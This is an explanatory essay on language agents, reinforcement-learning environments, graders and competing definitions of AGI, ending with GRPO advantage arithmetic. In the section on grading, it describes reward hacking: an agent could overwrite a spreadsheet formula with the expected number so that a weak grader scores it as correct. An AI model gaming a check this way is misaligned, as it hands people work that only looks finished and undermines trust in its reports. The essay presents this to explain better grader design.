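# Language agents and digital environments as a route to general artificial intelligence

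## What language agents are and what "general" could mean

A language agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that acts through software. As well as writing replies, it can open files, query databases, run code and click buttons, then read the result and continue. AI companies now train such agents through reinforcement learning (RL). They assemble large collections of digital tasks, let a model attempt them, score the attempts and adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. It is an open question whether enough of this training, in enough different software, could lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The answer depends partly on how well the training works and partly on what "general" means. Definitions differ so much that a system could satisfy one and fail another.

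Agents are an old idea in AI. Yao's Princeton doctoral thesis, *Language Agents* (2024), presented language agents as a new category that uses large language models to reason in order to act, whereas earlier agents depended on elaborate hand-written rules or on learning from scratch. His tasks, which he grouped under "digital automation", took place on the web and in code. Su's early essay, *Language agents*, focused on the difference in environment. Programmers used to build an agent for one environment, usually a simulated or much simplified one, but a language agent can move between several. Asked how someone's average weekly sleep has changed over six months, it might fetch the data from a database, compute the averages in Python and draw the chart in Excel, connecting steps that a person used to have to connect. Su added that the agents of the time were still very unstable at this.

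### The loop, in a spreadsheet

Suppose someone gives an agent a workbook of March expenses and asks it to find and correct an error. The workbook shows 11,460, but the bank statement shows 11,700.

The model receives the instruction together with a description of its tools, such as one for reading cells and one for writing them. It replies with a request to read column B. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the contents as text, which show 31 entries in rows 2 to 32 and a formula in row 33 that adds only rows 2 to 31. The entry in row 32 is 240, which is exactly the amount missing from the total. The model then sends a request to write a corrected formula, reads the cell again, gets back 11,700 and closes with a message that the total is now right. The whole process is a loop in which the model reads the situation, chooses an action, sees the result and continues from there.

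This example has five parts, and the rest of the subject depends on distinguishing them. The model takes in text and produces the next action. The harness is the software around the model. It supplies the model's instructions and tools, runs its requests, controls how much of the earlier exchange remains in its input, and sets the working procedure. The environment consists of the workbook and the spreadsheet program. The task is to correct this error in this workbook. The grader, which the agent may never see, scores the attempt. Here it could be a short script that opens the saved file and checks the total.

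People often say "the agent" when they mean the model, which leads them to misjudge how much the model contributed. According to Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent's score measures the harness and the model working together. In one setup for long coding jobs, a first agent broke a product specification into a list of tasks, and a second built the features one at a time and left written notes for the next session. Anthropic found that such design choices substantially affected the results. A higher score can therefore come from a better model, a better harness or both, and a comparison between two models means little unless the harness is the same or the difference is known.

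Grading an agent's work is harder than it looks. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, the full record of an attempt, from the outcome, the state of the environment at the end. An agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. Likewise, the closing message about the March total is part of the transcript, while the outcome is the state of the workbook. Even a grader that opens the file can be fooled. If it checks only the number in row 33, the agent can pass by typing 11,700 over the formula, and the total will be wrong as soon as anyone edits an expense. A better script would change an expense and check whether the total updates. Getting a high score through a gap like this is called reward hacking.

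Graders can also be too strict. Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy during a flight-booking task from τ2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. By Anthropic's account, its solution was better for the customer than the expected one, but the grader marked it as a failure. A program that checks for specific conditions is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it tends to reject valid answers that its author did not foresee. A second language model scoring against a rubric is better suited to open-ended work, but it needs calibration against human experts, who are slow and expensive. Because a model's output varies from run to run, testers also repeat each task and report a pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed.

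### Where an environment ends and a task begins

Everyday usage blurs the environment and the task, and for the claim about general intelligence the blur does real damage. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, offer a definition that separates them. They treat an environment as an executable set of rules, which they write as

E = (S, A, T, O, Ω, Y).

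S is the set of possible states of the workbook, including the contents of cells that the agent has not looked at. A is the set of actions that the interface allows. T, the transition rule, determines how an action changes the state. For example, writing a new number in row 5 also changes the result of every formula that depends on it. O is the set of things the agent could observe, and Ω determines which of them it does observe in a given state. A tool that returns one column at a time, for instance, hides the others. Y is the set of feedback signals, such as error messages, test results, scores and notices that the session is over.

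A task x = (g, c, ρ₀, v) is defined separately from the environment and consists of a goal g, constraints c, starting conditions ρ₀ and a verifier v that decides whether the attempt succeeded. "Correct the March total", "sort the expenses by date" and "draw a chart of travel costs without touching the raw data" are three tasks in the same environment, because the same tools do the same things to the same kind of file. Moving the expenses into an accounting system that forbids overwriting entries changes the environment. Even if the goal is still to correct the March total, the agent now has to add a reversing entry instead of overwriting the old one.

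Zhang and colleagues compare two programs by the records of observations, actions and signals that an agent would accumulate in each over a fixed number of steps. If no strategy in the chosen set makes the two records differ statistically, the distance between the programs is zero and they count as one environment for the agent, even if their code differs. Rewriting the spreadsheet program in another programming language therefore doesn't add an environment, but a small change to what the tools return may. By this standard, ten thousand spreadsheet tasks can still provide practice in only one environment, which is why Zhang and colleagues distinguish between adding attempts, adding tasks and adding environments.

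The boundary between environment and task is not perfectly clean, because scores and test results are among the environment's signals, while the verifier belongs to the task. It seems sensible to count feedback the agent receives while working as part of the environment, and the final verdict as part of the task. Older writing also uses these words differently. In Chollet's formal definition of intelligence, which matters below, a "task" includes the rules and the scoring, so the whole of chess is one task.

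### Competing definitions of AGI

According to Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, a small group of researchers adopted the term AGI during the lean 1990s, when talk of building thinking machines could make a person look like a crank. Musser also distinguishes the level of an ability from its generality, which current usage conflates. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models were barely articulate, but they were general in the sense that one could ask them almost anything. On that basis, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived. Others set a much higher bar. In September 2026, OpenAI's president suggested that GPT-6 Astra might turn out to mark the arrival of AGI, but Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that the organisers of a test on which it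 had scored close to the maximum denied that the score was proof.

The best-known definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* divides this into breadth, meaning competence across many kinds of work, and autonomy, meaning that nobody has to direct each step. "Most" could refer to occupations, hours or wages. Physical work is economically valuable too, so an excellent agent confined to software might still fall short, depending on how "most" is measured. The definition also includes no requirement about how a system learns, so one that needed a million practice runs for each job would qualify as readily as one that needed an afternoon. OpenAI has since adopted new principles that give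 AGI less weight, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that judging a system's intelligence requires knowing how it acquired its skills. A person who plays chess well must have learned the game, and could have used the same ability to learn many other things. A chess program's skill may instead reflect the intelligence of its programmers. With unlimited training data or built-in knowledge, developers can give a system any level of skill at a chosen task without making it better at handling new ones. Chollet defines the intelligence of a system as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", and he corrects for what the system knew at the outset (its priors), how much practice it had (its experience), and how far the test situations differ from the practised ones (generalization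 difficulty). If two systems have similar priors and equal practice on tasks not known in advance, the one that ends up more skilful is the more intelligent.

He also grades generalization. A system with local generalization handles new examples of a familiar kind, as when an image classifier recognises a cat in a photograph that was not in its training set. A system with broad generalization copes with unforeseen situations across a whole category of activity, and his example is a robot that can walk into any kitchen and make coffee. Extreme generalization extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, and he uses "generality" to mean extreme generalization across the range of human experience. Measuring the upper grades requires tasks that are new to both the system and its developers. This condition is hard to meet for language agents, because a company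 that knows a public test can build practice environments that resemble it.

Chollet's definition has two limits. He offers it as a useful tool, not as the one true definition, and he uses "learning" in a narrower sense than the everyday one. In his test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must infer the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, then apply that rule to a new grid. *PotARCin* (2026), a study of what ARC scores measure, points out that the skill in question is the rule the solver works out within the puzzle. The solver doesn't have to retain anything for the next puzzle. Chollet's basic formalism likewise starts the system afresh for each task, although he says it could be extended to lifelong learning.

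A third definition comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of AI experts and of forecasters with strong track records. It requires a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. Running the system may cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. This definition is easier to meet than OpenAI's in that it excludes physical work, but much harder in that the system must succeed in every occupation covered. A system that surpassed strong professionals everywhere except in, say, negotiation would not be AGI. The cost limit also rules out a system that succeeds only by using enormous amounts of computing on each job.

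Other forecasters use looser or different tests. FutureSearch compares predictions of when most purely cognitive labour will be automatable at better quality, speed and cost than human work, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute's test uses "every" instead of "most". 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that a definition used on the forecasting site Metaculus is both too strict, because it includes the lagging field of robotics, and too loose, because it requires neither long independent work nor new scientific insight. An AI might meet that definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

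### What the claim could mean

With these definitions in hand, the claim that practice on digital tasks leads to general AI splits into three readings:

- (a) Agents trained on digital tasks will do most of the work that people do on computers.
- (b) Such agents will learn unfamiliar things as people do.
- (c) Such agents will automate enough AI research to find whatever is still missing.

Reading (a), about computer work, is close to the FutureSearch definition and to the non-physical part of OpenAI's. It does not require an agent to learn quickly. If companies can build practice environments for most kinds of office work, and rebuild them whenever the work changes, then the skill agents gain from that practice may be enough. Chollet accepts that task performance is the right measure when people only want the system to do that task as specified. Tests in which agents operate real applications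 or carry out workflows of many steps provide some evidence about (a). But these tests can include only work that someone has turned into a task with a grader, so results from actual workplaces should count for more. Those results include whether the finished work was usable, how often a person had to step in, how the agent did on long jobs and on the tenth repetition, and what it all cost. The amount of office work that is hard to turn into graded tasks also matters. High test scores with little change in completed work would count against (a).

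The same scores are weak evidence for reading (b), because an agent may do well on work that resembles its training. More relevant evidence would be how well the agent performs under rules that neither it nor its developers had seen before, relative to how much practice it needed. ARC-AGI-3, a descendant of Chollet's puzzles, tests this by putting an agent into an unfamiliar game without instructions, so that it must discover both the rules and the aim. Business Standard reports that ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, cautions that these games are closed and rule-bound in a way that the real world is not. Training experiments can address the question more directly by holding back whole environments and checking whether practice elsewhere improves performance in them.

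An agent that masters a new application in five minutes may have trained on thousands of others, which makes it hard to tell how much of its speed comes from an ability to learn quickly. People also bring decades of experience to a new job, so earlier training alone does not disqualify the agent. But the amount of training matters on Chollet's view, and it matters to Joscha Bach, one of the AGI pioneers in Musser's article, who thinks a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a human and still learn better. Reading (b) also requires the agent to keep what it learns, as an employee who works out an odd accounting system on Monday still knows it on Thursday. Evidence that an agent can infer rules within one session does not show that it can retain them.

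Under reading (c), the route is indirect. Training on digital tasks may never produce a general learner by itself, but it may produce a system good enough at AI research to discover what would. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* includes survey questions about the underlying mechanism, in which AI improves the development of AI and capabilities then grow explosively, as some experts expect. The answers are useful evidence of what informed people believe, but they can't replace observing research.

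AI research is mostly computer work, so (c) resembles a special case of (a) that covers only one occupation. That occupation may still be hard to automate, because it includes choosing which questions to pursue and noticing when a promising result is wrong, and it is hard to write a grader for either. Progress toward (c) could be judged by how much of a research project agents complete without human direction, whether other researchers accept the results, and whether AI development speeds up as agents do more of the work. Development might not speed up even with excellent agents, if it is limited by computing power or by experiments that take weeks to run. And if what agents lack is the ability to learn continually from experience, they would have to work out how to create that ability without being able to use it in their research.

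## The argument that practice on many digital tasks will produce general agents

The expectation that training on digital tasks will lead to general AI rests on three premises:

1. Language models already know enough about software, and about what people want from it, to try sensible actions in a program they have not practised on.
2. Practice in enough different environments produces a general ability to handle new ones, rather than a separate skill for each.
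3. Software can supply this practice, because developers can repeat digital tasks cheaply, reset them and check the results automatically, and because the tasks include much of the work that people pay for.

If all three premises are true, a company that trains a language model on a large and varied enough collection of digital tasks should end up with a general agent. Yao argued in detail for the premises about prior knowledge and software. In 2016, before language models could play any part in the plan, OpenAI asserted the remaining premise, that training on varied tasks produces general ability. The founders of Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, gave numerical estimates for the same idea in 2025.

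### Why knowledge had to come first

OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) was an early attempt to get general agents from varied software. It offered about a thousand environments, including Flash games, browser tasks and the video game GTA V. An agent saw the pixels on the screen and operated a virtual keyboard and mouse, so in principle it could practise on any program that a person can use. OpenAI wanted a single agent that could use its experience in these environments to master unfamiliar ones quickly, and thought this would be "a major step towards general intelligence". Clark (2016), a member of the launch team, wrote in *Issue 19* of his newsletter Import AI that environments and computation were replacing fixed datasets as AI's strategic battleground.

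OpenAI saw a problem with how researchers trained the agents of the day, starting each one from scratch and letting it press keys at random through tens of millions of trials until something earned a reward. It hoped that practice on a wide enough range of tasks would teach an agent about the world. But an agent that starts with no knowledge has trouble learning from practice in a web browser. On some of Universe's browser tasks, RL agents could not find a way to succeed, so the developers first had to train them to imitate recordings of people. *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) developed the browser side of the project into a platform for web tasks and also combined imitation with RL.

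*Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) described how learning can stall on tasks such as booking a flight. One mistake can ruin the whole sequence of actions, and an agent that never completes the sequence never receives a reward to learn from.

Prior knowledge can make an agent's first successes far more frequent. Suppose a booking takes ten steps, and at each step the page offers 20 things to click, of which one is right. An agent that clicks at random will succeed about once in 20¹⁰ attempts, or once in ten trillion. An agent whose prior knowledge lets it choose correctly half the time will succeed about once in 2¹⁰ attempts, or once in a thousand. It still almost always fails, but a developer can run a thousand attempts, and RL can reinforce each success. The argument assumes only that prior knowledge makes success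 frequent enough for RL to start improving the agent.

Yao encountered the problem in text adventure games, where the player types commands such as "move rug". The game Zork1 recognises 697 words, which makes more than 200 billion possible four-word commands, nearly all of them useless. Yao's thesis describes an agent called CALM, in which GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, proposed a short list of plausible commands and an RL agent learned to choose among them. On 28 games that were not in GPT-2's additional training, CALM averaged 9.4% of the available score, against 5.6% for the best earlier agent that had no special help from the game. The average fell to 6.8% without GPT-2's general training on text and to 1.8% without RL, so practice was contributing more than prior knowledge at that stage.

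But the practice did not teach the agent much about the games. In another experiment, Yao and his collaborators replaced every description and command with a meaningless code, so that "open trap" became something like 0x16bb110. The RL agent's average score over 12 games rose slightly, from 21% to 25%. It had been memorising which string to send in response to which, using the English only as labels. In an interview about this period, Yao said that RL agents ran through millions of steps and overfitted to the game, while people do reasonably well on a first attempt because they think about what they see.

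This led him to add thinking to the list of things an agent can do. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, took the set of actions available in an environment, A, and enlarged it to

Â = A ∪ L,

where L is the set of everything that can be expressed in language. An action from L is a thought. It changes nothing in the environment, but the agent adds it to the record from which it chooses its next action. An agent working on the March expenses might write "the gap is 240, so look for an entry of 240 that the formula leaves out" before it reads the column.

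Adding thoughts to an agent's possible actions would make exploration worse if the agent chose at random. Yao later illustrated this with two boxes, one of which contains a million dollars. A random choice is worth half a million on average, but if someone adds infinitely many empty boxes, it is worth nothing. Thoughts are like the empty boxes, since there is no end of them and none earns a reward directly. The method is feasible only because a language model doesn't choose its thoughts at random, having been trained on a great deal of text in which people reason their way to a sensible next step. Yao admitted he could not fully explain why this works as well as it does.

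In the first experiments, the team used PaLM-540B, a large Google model, without changing it, and showed it one or two worked examples. It beat agents trained by imitation or RL on 1,000 to 100,000 tasks, by 34 percentage points in a text-based household game called ALFWorld and by 10 points in WebShop, a simulated online shop. But on questions that required combining facts from several Wikipedia pages, the method got only 27.4% right, slightly less than the same model reasoning without any searches (29.4%) and far less than the best specially trained system (67.5%). Smaller versions of PaLM still needed practice despite their prior knowledge. They did worse with this method than with any of the three alternatives until the team trained them on 3,000 successful examples, after which it became the best of the four.

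*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation of the ALFWorld result. In its experiments, the model's performance depended on how closely the worked example resembled the task, not on alternating thoughts with actions or on the content of the thoughts. Even replacing a word in the example with a synonym could lower performance. If this is right, the model was copying more than it was reasoning. The first premise could still hold, because copying an example can also produce the occasional success that RL needs. But the premise is weaker for software unlike anything the model has seen, which a general agent would have to handle.

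Yao drew a general account from this history in his 2025 essay *The Second Half*. He wrote that RL has three ingredients: the algorithm, the environment and the priors, meaning what the agent knows before it starts. Researchers focused on algorithms for decades. OpenAI then worked on environments with Universe, hoping to turn the whole digital world into a game and solve it. The company never came close to solving web navigation, and agents that learned one domain could not use their skills in another. The missing ingredient was prior knowledge from language, which came from work unrelated to RL. Yao argued that once agents had this knowledge, the algorithm might be the least important of the three.

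### Whether variety produces generality

Yao wrote in the same essay that "RL finally generalizes". A few months later, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, wrote in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* that RL produces abilities that generalise poorly and deteriorate quickly outside the situations in which the model trained. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because a training recipe can be general even if every model it produces is a collection of narrow skills. Yao's evidence was that a single recipe works for software engineering, mathematics, creative writing and mouse-and-keyboard tasks. Barnett and his co-authors were describing how a trained model performs in situations it was not trained for.

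Such a collection might be enough for reading (a), which is about computer work, but reading (b), which is about learning unfamiliar things as people do, needs the full second premise.

The argument is roughly that a model trained in three programs can score well by memorising the quirks of each. With thousands of programs, memorising becomes a harder way to score well than learning a procedure for working out how any program behaves. A model that has learned such a procedure can use it in a program it has never seen.

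Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, questioned this reasoning in *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* (2020). He described training as a search across a landscape where lower ground means better performance. For any environment, he asked how much lower general intelligences lie than everything else, and whether the slopes lead down to them. The "easy paths" hypothesis holds that many environments have such slopes, while the "hard paths" hypothesis holds that few do and that most training ends in a valley where the model has only specialised skills. Ngo wrote that even complex environments made up of many separate tasks might fail to produce general intelligence.

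His main evidence was the history of AI. Researchers once expected chess, and later other games, to require general intelligence, but each time training produced a system that was good only at that game. Feedback always concerns performance on a particular task, and nobody has a principled way to reward a model for doing the task in a way that carries over to others. Large networks are also very good at memorising, even when the feedback is random, so it could take an enormous number of environments to make memorising inefficient.

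Human evolution produced general intelligence in an environment nobody designed for that purpose. Ngo argued that this tells us little about whether other undesigned environments would do the same, because only creatures that became intelligent can ask the question. He expected that if other animals had as many neurons as humans, without the extra weight or energy use, and evolved for a hundred million years, most would become better at their existing way of life without ever doing advanced mathematics. Human intelligence may have needed a combination of large groups, flexible hands, long childhoods and many other features, and developers don't know which of these a training environment would have to reproduce.

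In the discussion under the essay, one commenter objected that environments were not what held AI back, and that Universe, for example, had not failed for lack of tasks. Ngo conceded that the claim was much weaker for the present than for the coming decades. He also agreed that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, had moved him toward thinking that the environment mattered less than he had supposed. GPT-3 had picked up many human-like concepts after being trained only to predict text, although he doubted that it could reason. The historical evidence for the hard paths hypothesis comes from agents that started from nothing, whereas a language agent begins its practice with a broad set of concepts and may be in a much more favourable position. But the point about feedback applies to language agents as it did to chess programs.

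In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton gave a different reason for moving from text to practice. They argued that AI is approaching the limit of what it can learn from human data in fields such as mathematics, coding and science, and that further progress will have to come mainly from agents' own interactions with their environments. A system that learns only from people's writing has trouble getting past what people know, but it could find out what works by acting. The agents they propose would learn from long streams of experience and from measurable consequences, such as a user's resting heart rate for a health assistant. This argument supports learning by practice in general, but it supports today's collections of separate tasks less strongly, since their environments reset after each episode. Sutton also doubts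 that language models are the right foundation, an objection tied to how agents learn after training.

If variety matters most, we need to specify what varies. Zhang and colleagues complain that researchers use the term "environment scaling" for three different activities. They define each activity by the probability distribution it widens. In their notation, τ is the record of one attempt, x is a task and E is an environment.

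| What developers add | Distribution widened | What stays the same | Expected gain | With the expenses workbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | p(τ given E, x) | Rules and tasks | Skill at those tasks | A thousand more tries at correcting the March total |
| Tasks | p(x given E) | Rules | Skill at new goals under the same rules | Sorting, charting and auditing the same kind of file |
| Environments | p(E) | Nothing in particular | Ability to adapt when the rules change | An accounting system that forbids overwriting |

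Adding environments also adds tasks and attempts, but the reverse does not hold. Under this scheme, a new environment must be something an agent can enter repeatedly and act in freely under changed rules. By that standard, Zhang and colleagues classify the system InfiniteWeb as a way of adding tasks, because it only checks that the parts of a site needed for particular tasks work. EnvScaler, which generates sets of tools with different rules, does add environments.

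Zhang and colleagues' central claim is that agents often fail when the rules shift because they have trained in too few worlds, and that more attempts or tasks in the same worlds won't help. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow that training in more worlds will produce general agents. An agent that fails in a new program may need more programs to practise in, or it may be stuck in the kind of valley that Ngo described, where each added program yields one more narrow skill. Experiments that hold back whole environments from training can help distinguish these possibilities.

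### The GPT-3 analogy

Barnett and his co-authors made the boldest prediction about training on varied environments, based on the history of language models. Before GPT-3, developers trained a model on general text and then fine-tuned it separately for each job. GPT-3 could do many jobs when given a few examples in its prompt, often better than the specialised models, and the main change was scale. In June 2025, they argued that RL was still at the earlier stage, with developers fine-tuning models on a small number of environments. They predicted that training across thousands of diverse environments would produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks.

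They estimated how much practice that would involve from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Its RL stage used about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, a person would need 3 million minutes to work through them, or about six years without a break. The computing for this stage came to about 6 × 10²³ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic). One can write the relationship as

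C = T × n × k,

where C is the total computing, T is the time a person would need to do every task once, n is how many times the model attempts each task, and k is the computing per attempt for each year of human task time. For DeepSeek-R1, n × k comes to about 10²³ FLOP per year. A budget comparable to what leading companies were then spending on pre-training, the initial training on text, would be about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a thousand times as much. If n and k stay the same, T also grows a thousandfold, to about 6,000 years.

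Barnett and colleagues acknowledged that their estimate depends heavily on that condition. The number of attempts at each task is the group size (how many times the model tries a task before the training algorithm compares the results) multiplied by the number of epochs (passes through the whole collection). If developers had a model attempt each task ten times as often, the same budget would cover only 600 years of tasks. A larger model would also use up the budget faster, because it needs more computing per attempt. They settled on roughly 10,000 years as the right order of magnitude.

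They compared this with the human effort that went into Windows Server 2008 or GTA V, each also on the order of 10,000 years. The comparison probably mixes units, because the DeepSeek figure assumes work around the clock, while estimates of software effort normally count working years of about 2,000 hours. Ten thousand years of uninterrupted tasks would be about 44,000 working years. The more serious limitation is that the calculation starts from a budget. It estimates how much practice a company could pay to run, not how much practice or variety a model needs before it can handle unfamiliar tasks.

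Total time is a poor measure of variety. Six thousand years could consist of about 600 million five-minute mathematics problems, or of about 330,000 projects that each take a month of working hours. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, the mathematics problems would be a vast number of tasks in effectively one environment.

Nobody could write so many tasks by hand, so Barnett and colleagues proposed replication training. Developers give the model a detailed specification of an existing program and ask it to write one that behaves identically. A grader runs both programs on the same inputs and counts any difference as an error. Small command-line tools for encryption would come first, followed by websites, professional software and games. Like text, software is abundant on the internet. Long replication tasks also reward habits that agents of the time lacked, such as following instructions exactly,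 noticing earlier mistakes and not stopping when the work only looks finished.

Proponents of replication training acknowledged that good tests take a lot of engineering, and that programmers seldom need an exact copy of existing software. Another difficulty arises if agents need a variety of environments to become general. A model that replicates an encryption tool and then a game has two very different goals, but it may pursue both with the same editor, terminal and compiler. Unless developers also change the tools and the rules, replication training mostly adds tasks, not environments. It could plausibly produce an excellent general programmer without producing an agent that can use a hospital's booking system.

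Barnett and colleagues doubted that replication training would be the method that automates all labour, because a system could complete complex software projects from precise designs and still be poor at management, or at planning outside software. They saw it as a bridge to some later method. Their essay ends with a notice that Mechanize is hiring engineers to build RL environments, so they stood to gain if AI companies came to see environments as the bottleneck. This is no reason to dismiss their calculation, which anyone can check, but their prediction of a "GPT-3 moment" rests on analogy and on the judgement of people who sell RL environments.

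### Why software looks like the right place to practise

The third premise explains why so much of this effort goes into computer tasks, when agents could also practise in games, conversations or the physical world. In his *Research Statement*, Yao argued that robots and conversations with people are useful, but practice with them is slow and expensive. Games allow unlimited practice, but the resulting skills are hard to put to use. He thought digital work could avoid both problems, provided one could find tasks that are hard to do and easy to check. In WebShop, the agent searches through more than a million real products for one that fits a customer's request, and it may take any route. The grader only has to compare the purchased product with the request. In programming, tests check the result by running the code.

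In *ACT-1* (2022), the start-up Adept, which had trained a model to operate a web browser, described general intelligence as a system able to do "anything a human can do in front of a computer". Adept thought that training a model on every software tool in existence was a practical path to that goal. This definition almost guarantees that software is the right training ground, and it reduces the claim to reading (a), about computer work. Amazon hired Adept's chief executive and most of its staff before Adept could test the idea at full scale as an independent company (*Amazon Onboards Adept*).

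Each part of the premise is true of some digital tasks, but the argument needs enough tasks for which all the parts are true, and finding them has been a problem from the start. Only 100 of the 1,000 Flash games in OpenAI's first release of Universe came with a way to compute a reward. Many games showed a score on the screen, but OpenAI had to build a separate neural network to read it. Live websites are also hard to reset. For the flight-booking tasks, the developers used cached recordings of airline sites to avoid booking lots of real flights. Shi and colleagues likewise saved web traffic to build offline approximations of websites. The agent therefore practised on a copy, which could respond properly only to actions the developers had anticipated.

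Yao himself pointed to a tension between inexpensive practice and valuable work, which he called the utility problem. AI had beaten champions and passed difficult exams, yet by 2025 it had not changed the economy much. In *The Second Half*, he suggested that the way researchers set up tests was to blame. They let an agent work alone from start to finish because that makes grading automatic, whereas a real customer-service worker keeps talking to the customer. They also treat each task as separate, whereas a real programmer gets better at a codebase by working on it for months. Having agents work alone and start each task afresh also keeps digital practice inexpensive, so making training more like a job would give up some of the advantages that made software attractive for training.

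### Where the comparison with text breaks down

Language models could learn from text that people had already written for their own purposes, on every subject, so nobody had to decide what the models should practise. With environments, someone has to choose which software to include and what counts as success, and the easiest tasks to choose are those with a clear right answer. A collection could grow to thousands of years of practice and still lean heavily toward code and mathematics. Replication training also draws on something people made for their own purposes, existing software, but it uses all of that software for one kind of exercise.

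Text also provides more feedback than graded tasks that represent the same amount of human work. A model training on a document predicts each successive word and is corrected against the actual one, so GPT-3's 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) supplied about 300 billion corrections. In the simplest form of RL, an attempt that takes hours may yield a single score. Barnett and colleagues compared the tens of thousands of years people would have needed to write GPT-3's training text with the six years of tasks for DeepSeek-R1. The comparison shows that RL datasets were small when measured in human working time, but a year of writing and a year of graded tasks do not contain the same amount of information. Training with graders can also lead to reward hacking, a problem with no close parallel in next-word prediction.

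GPT-3 started with random parameters and had to learn everything from its text, whereas an agent starts practising with what it learned in pre-training. This difference favours the analogy, because an agent may need far less variety to learn to act than a language model needed to learn to write. However, GPT-3's history does not show how much variety an agent would need.

Even if more and better environments do produce more general agents, they may do so gradually. Ryan Greenblatt argued this in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), a reply to people who expected a leap once AI companies replaced their crude early environments with good ones. He thought better environments were already responsible for a substantial part of the progress of late 2024 and 2025, and would keep contributing. But steady trends in AI are made up of many advances, each of which can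 look to insiders like a reason for a jump, and progress would slow without the next one. Better environments therefore help sustain the existing trend, so they are not an additional reason to expect faster progress.

One objection is that companies had only recently begun to take the quality of environments seriously, so most of the benefit was still to come. Greenblatt answered that companies would have to divert the extra effort from other work that was nearly as productive. A leap in progress would require environments to be by far the best use of the money and companies to have missed most of the benefit so far, and he saw little public evidence that both were true. AI systems may also soon build good environments themselves, with each generation training the next. He accepted that this could speed up progress but expected the effect to be gradual, because models would help people build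 mediocre environments well before they could build excellent ones alone.

A weakness of the argument is that almost any advance can be declared part of the trend after the fact. The argument also concerns the speed of progress, measured mainly by the software tasks that agents can complete, whereas Barnett and colleagues predicted a new kind of ability. Agents could get better at long software tasks at a constant rate while their ability to cope with unfamiliar programs stayed flat or improved sharply. Extending the trend from 2025, Greenblatt expected that even at a steady pace, AI systems would within three years succeed at half of the self-contained, easily checked tasks that take a professional a month.

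Greenblatt did not rule out a leap either. He counted perhaps two advances in about twenty years that clearly broke the trend: deep learning at scale and, less certainly, the scaling of pre-training. Under the GPT-3 analogy, RL would repeat the second. The growth of RL up to 2025 had probably pushed progress somewhat above the trend, but not by enough to count as a break. His count suggests one break a decade, and he was sympathetic to rates from one in seven years to one in twenty. If breaks arrive at random, the chance of at least one in any three years is about 26%, or between 14% and 35% over his range. Better environments are only one possible cause of such a break.

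## How an agent learns from a digital task

Every argument for training in varied software depends on a model being able to gain skill from scored attempts. The model does this through a short procedure that the training software repeats many times. The arithmetic of that procedure explains why developers worry so much about how hard each task is, and why a model learns so little from a long task relative to the computation it requires.

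### One training step

In the March expenses example, the training software draws the task "correct the March total" from the collection and sets up several identical copies of the workbook. The model works on each copy separately. Its choices involve some randomness, so the attempts differ. In one it finds the formula that stops a row short, while in another it looks for a duplicate entry and gives up. The grader scores each result, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. The software then adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely, and draws another task. In practice, each training step covers many tasks at once. *DAPO* (2025) describes an openly published training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that used 512 mathematics problems per step with 16 attempts at each, or 8,192 attempts in total.

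The adjustment follows a policy gradient. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model produces attempt y at task x. For any attempt, calculus gives the direction in which to nudge the parameters θ so that this probability rises fastest, ∇ log π(y | x). A policy-gradient method averages these directions over G attempts, weighting each by a number A that expresses how good the attempt was:

g = (1/G) × Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x).

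Training raises the attempt's probability when A is positive and lowers it when A is negative. The model doesn't need to be shown a correct solution. Training also doesn't require a mathematical description of the spreadsheet program, because the program's responses don't depend on θ and drop out of the calculation.

The raw score would be a poor choice for A, since success at a task the model nearly always completes deserves little credit. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the most common method of this kind, compares attempts at the same task with one another. Each attempt's weight is its group-relative advantage:

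A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose two of eight attempts at the workbook succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets about −0.58. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

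| Successes out of eight | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure | Group standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
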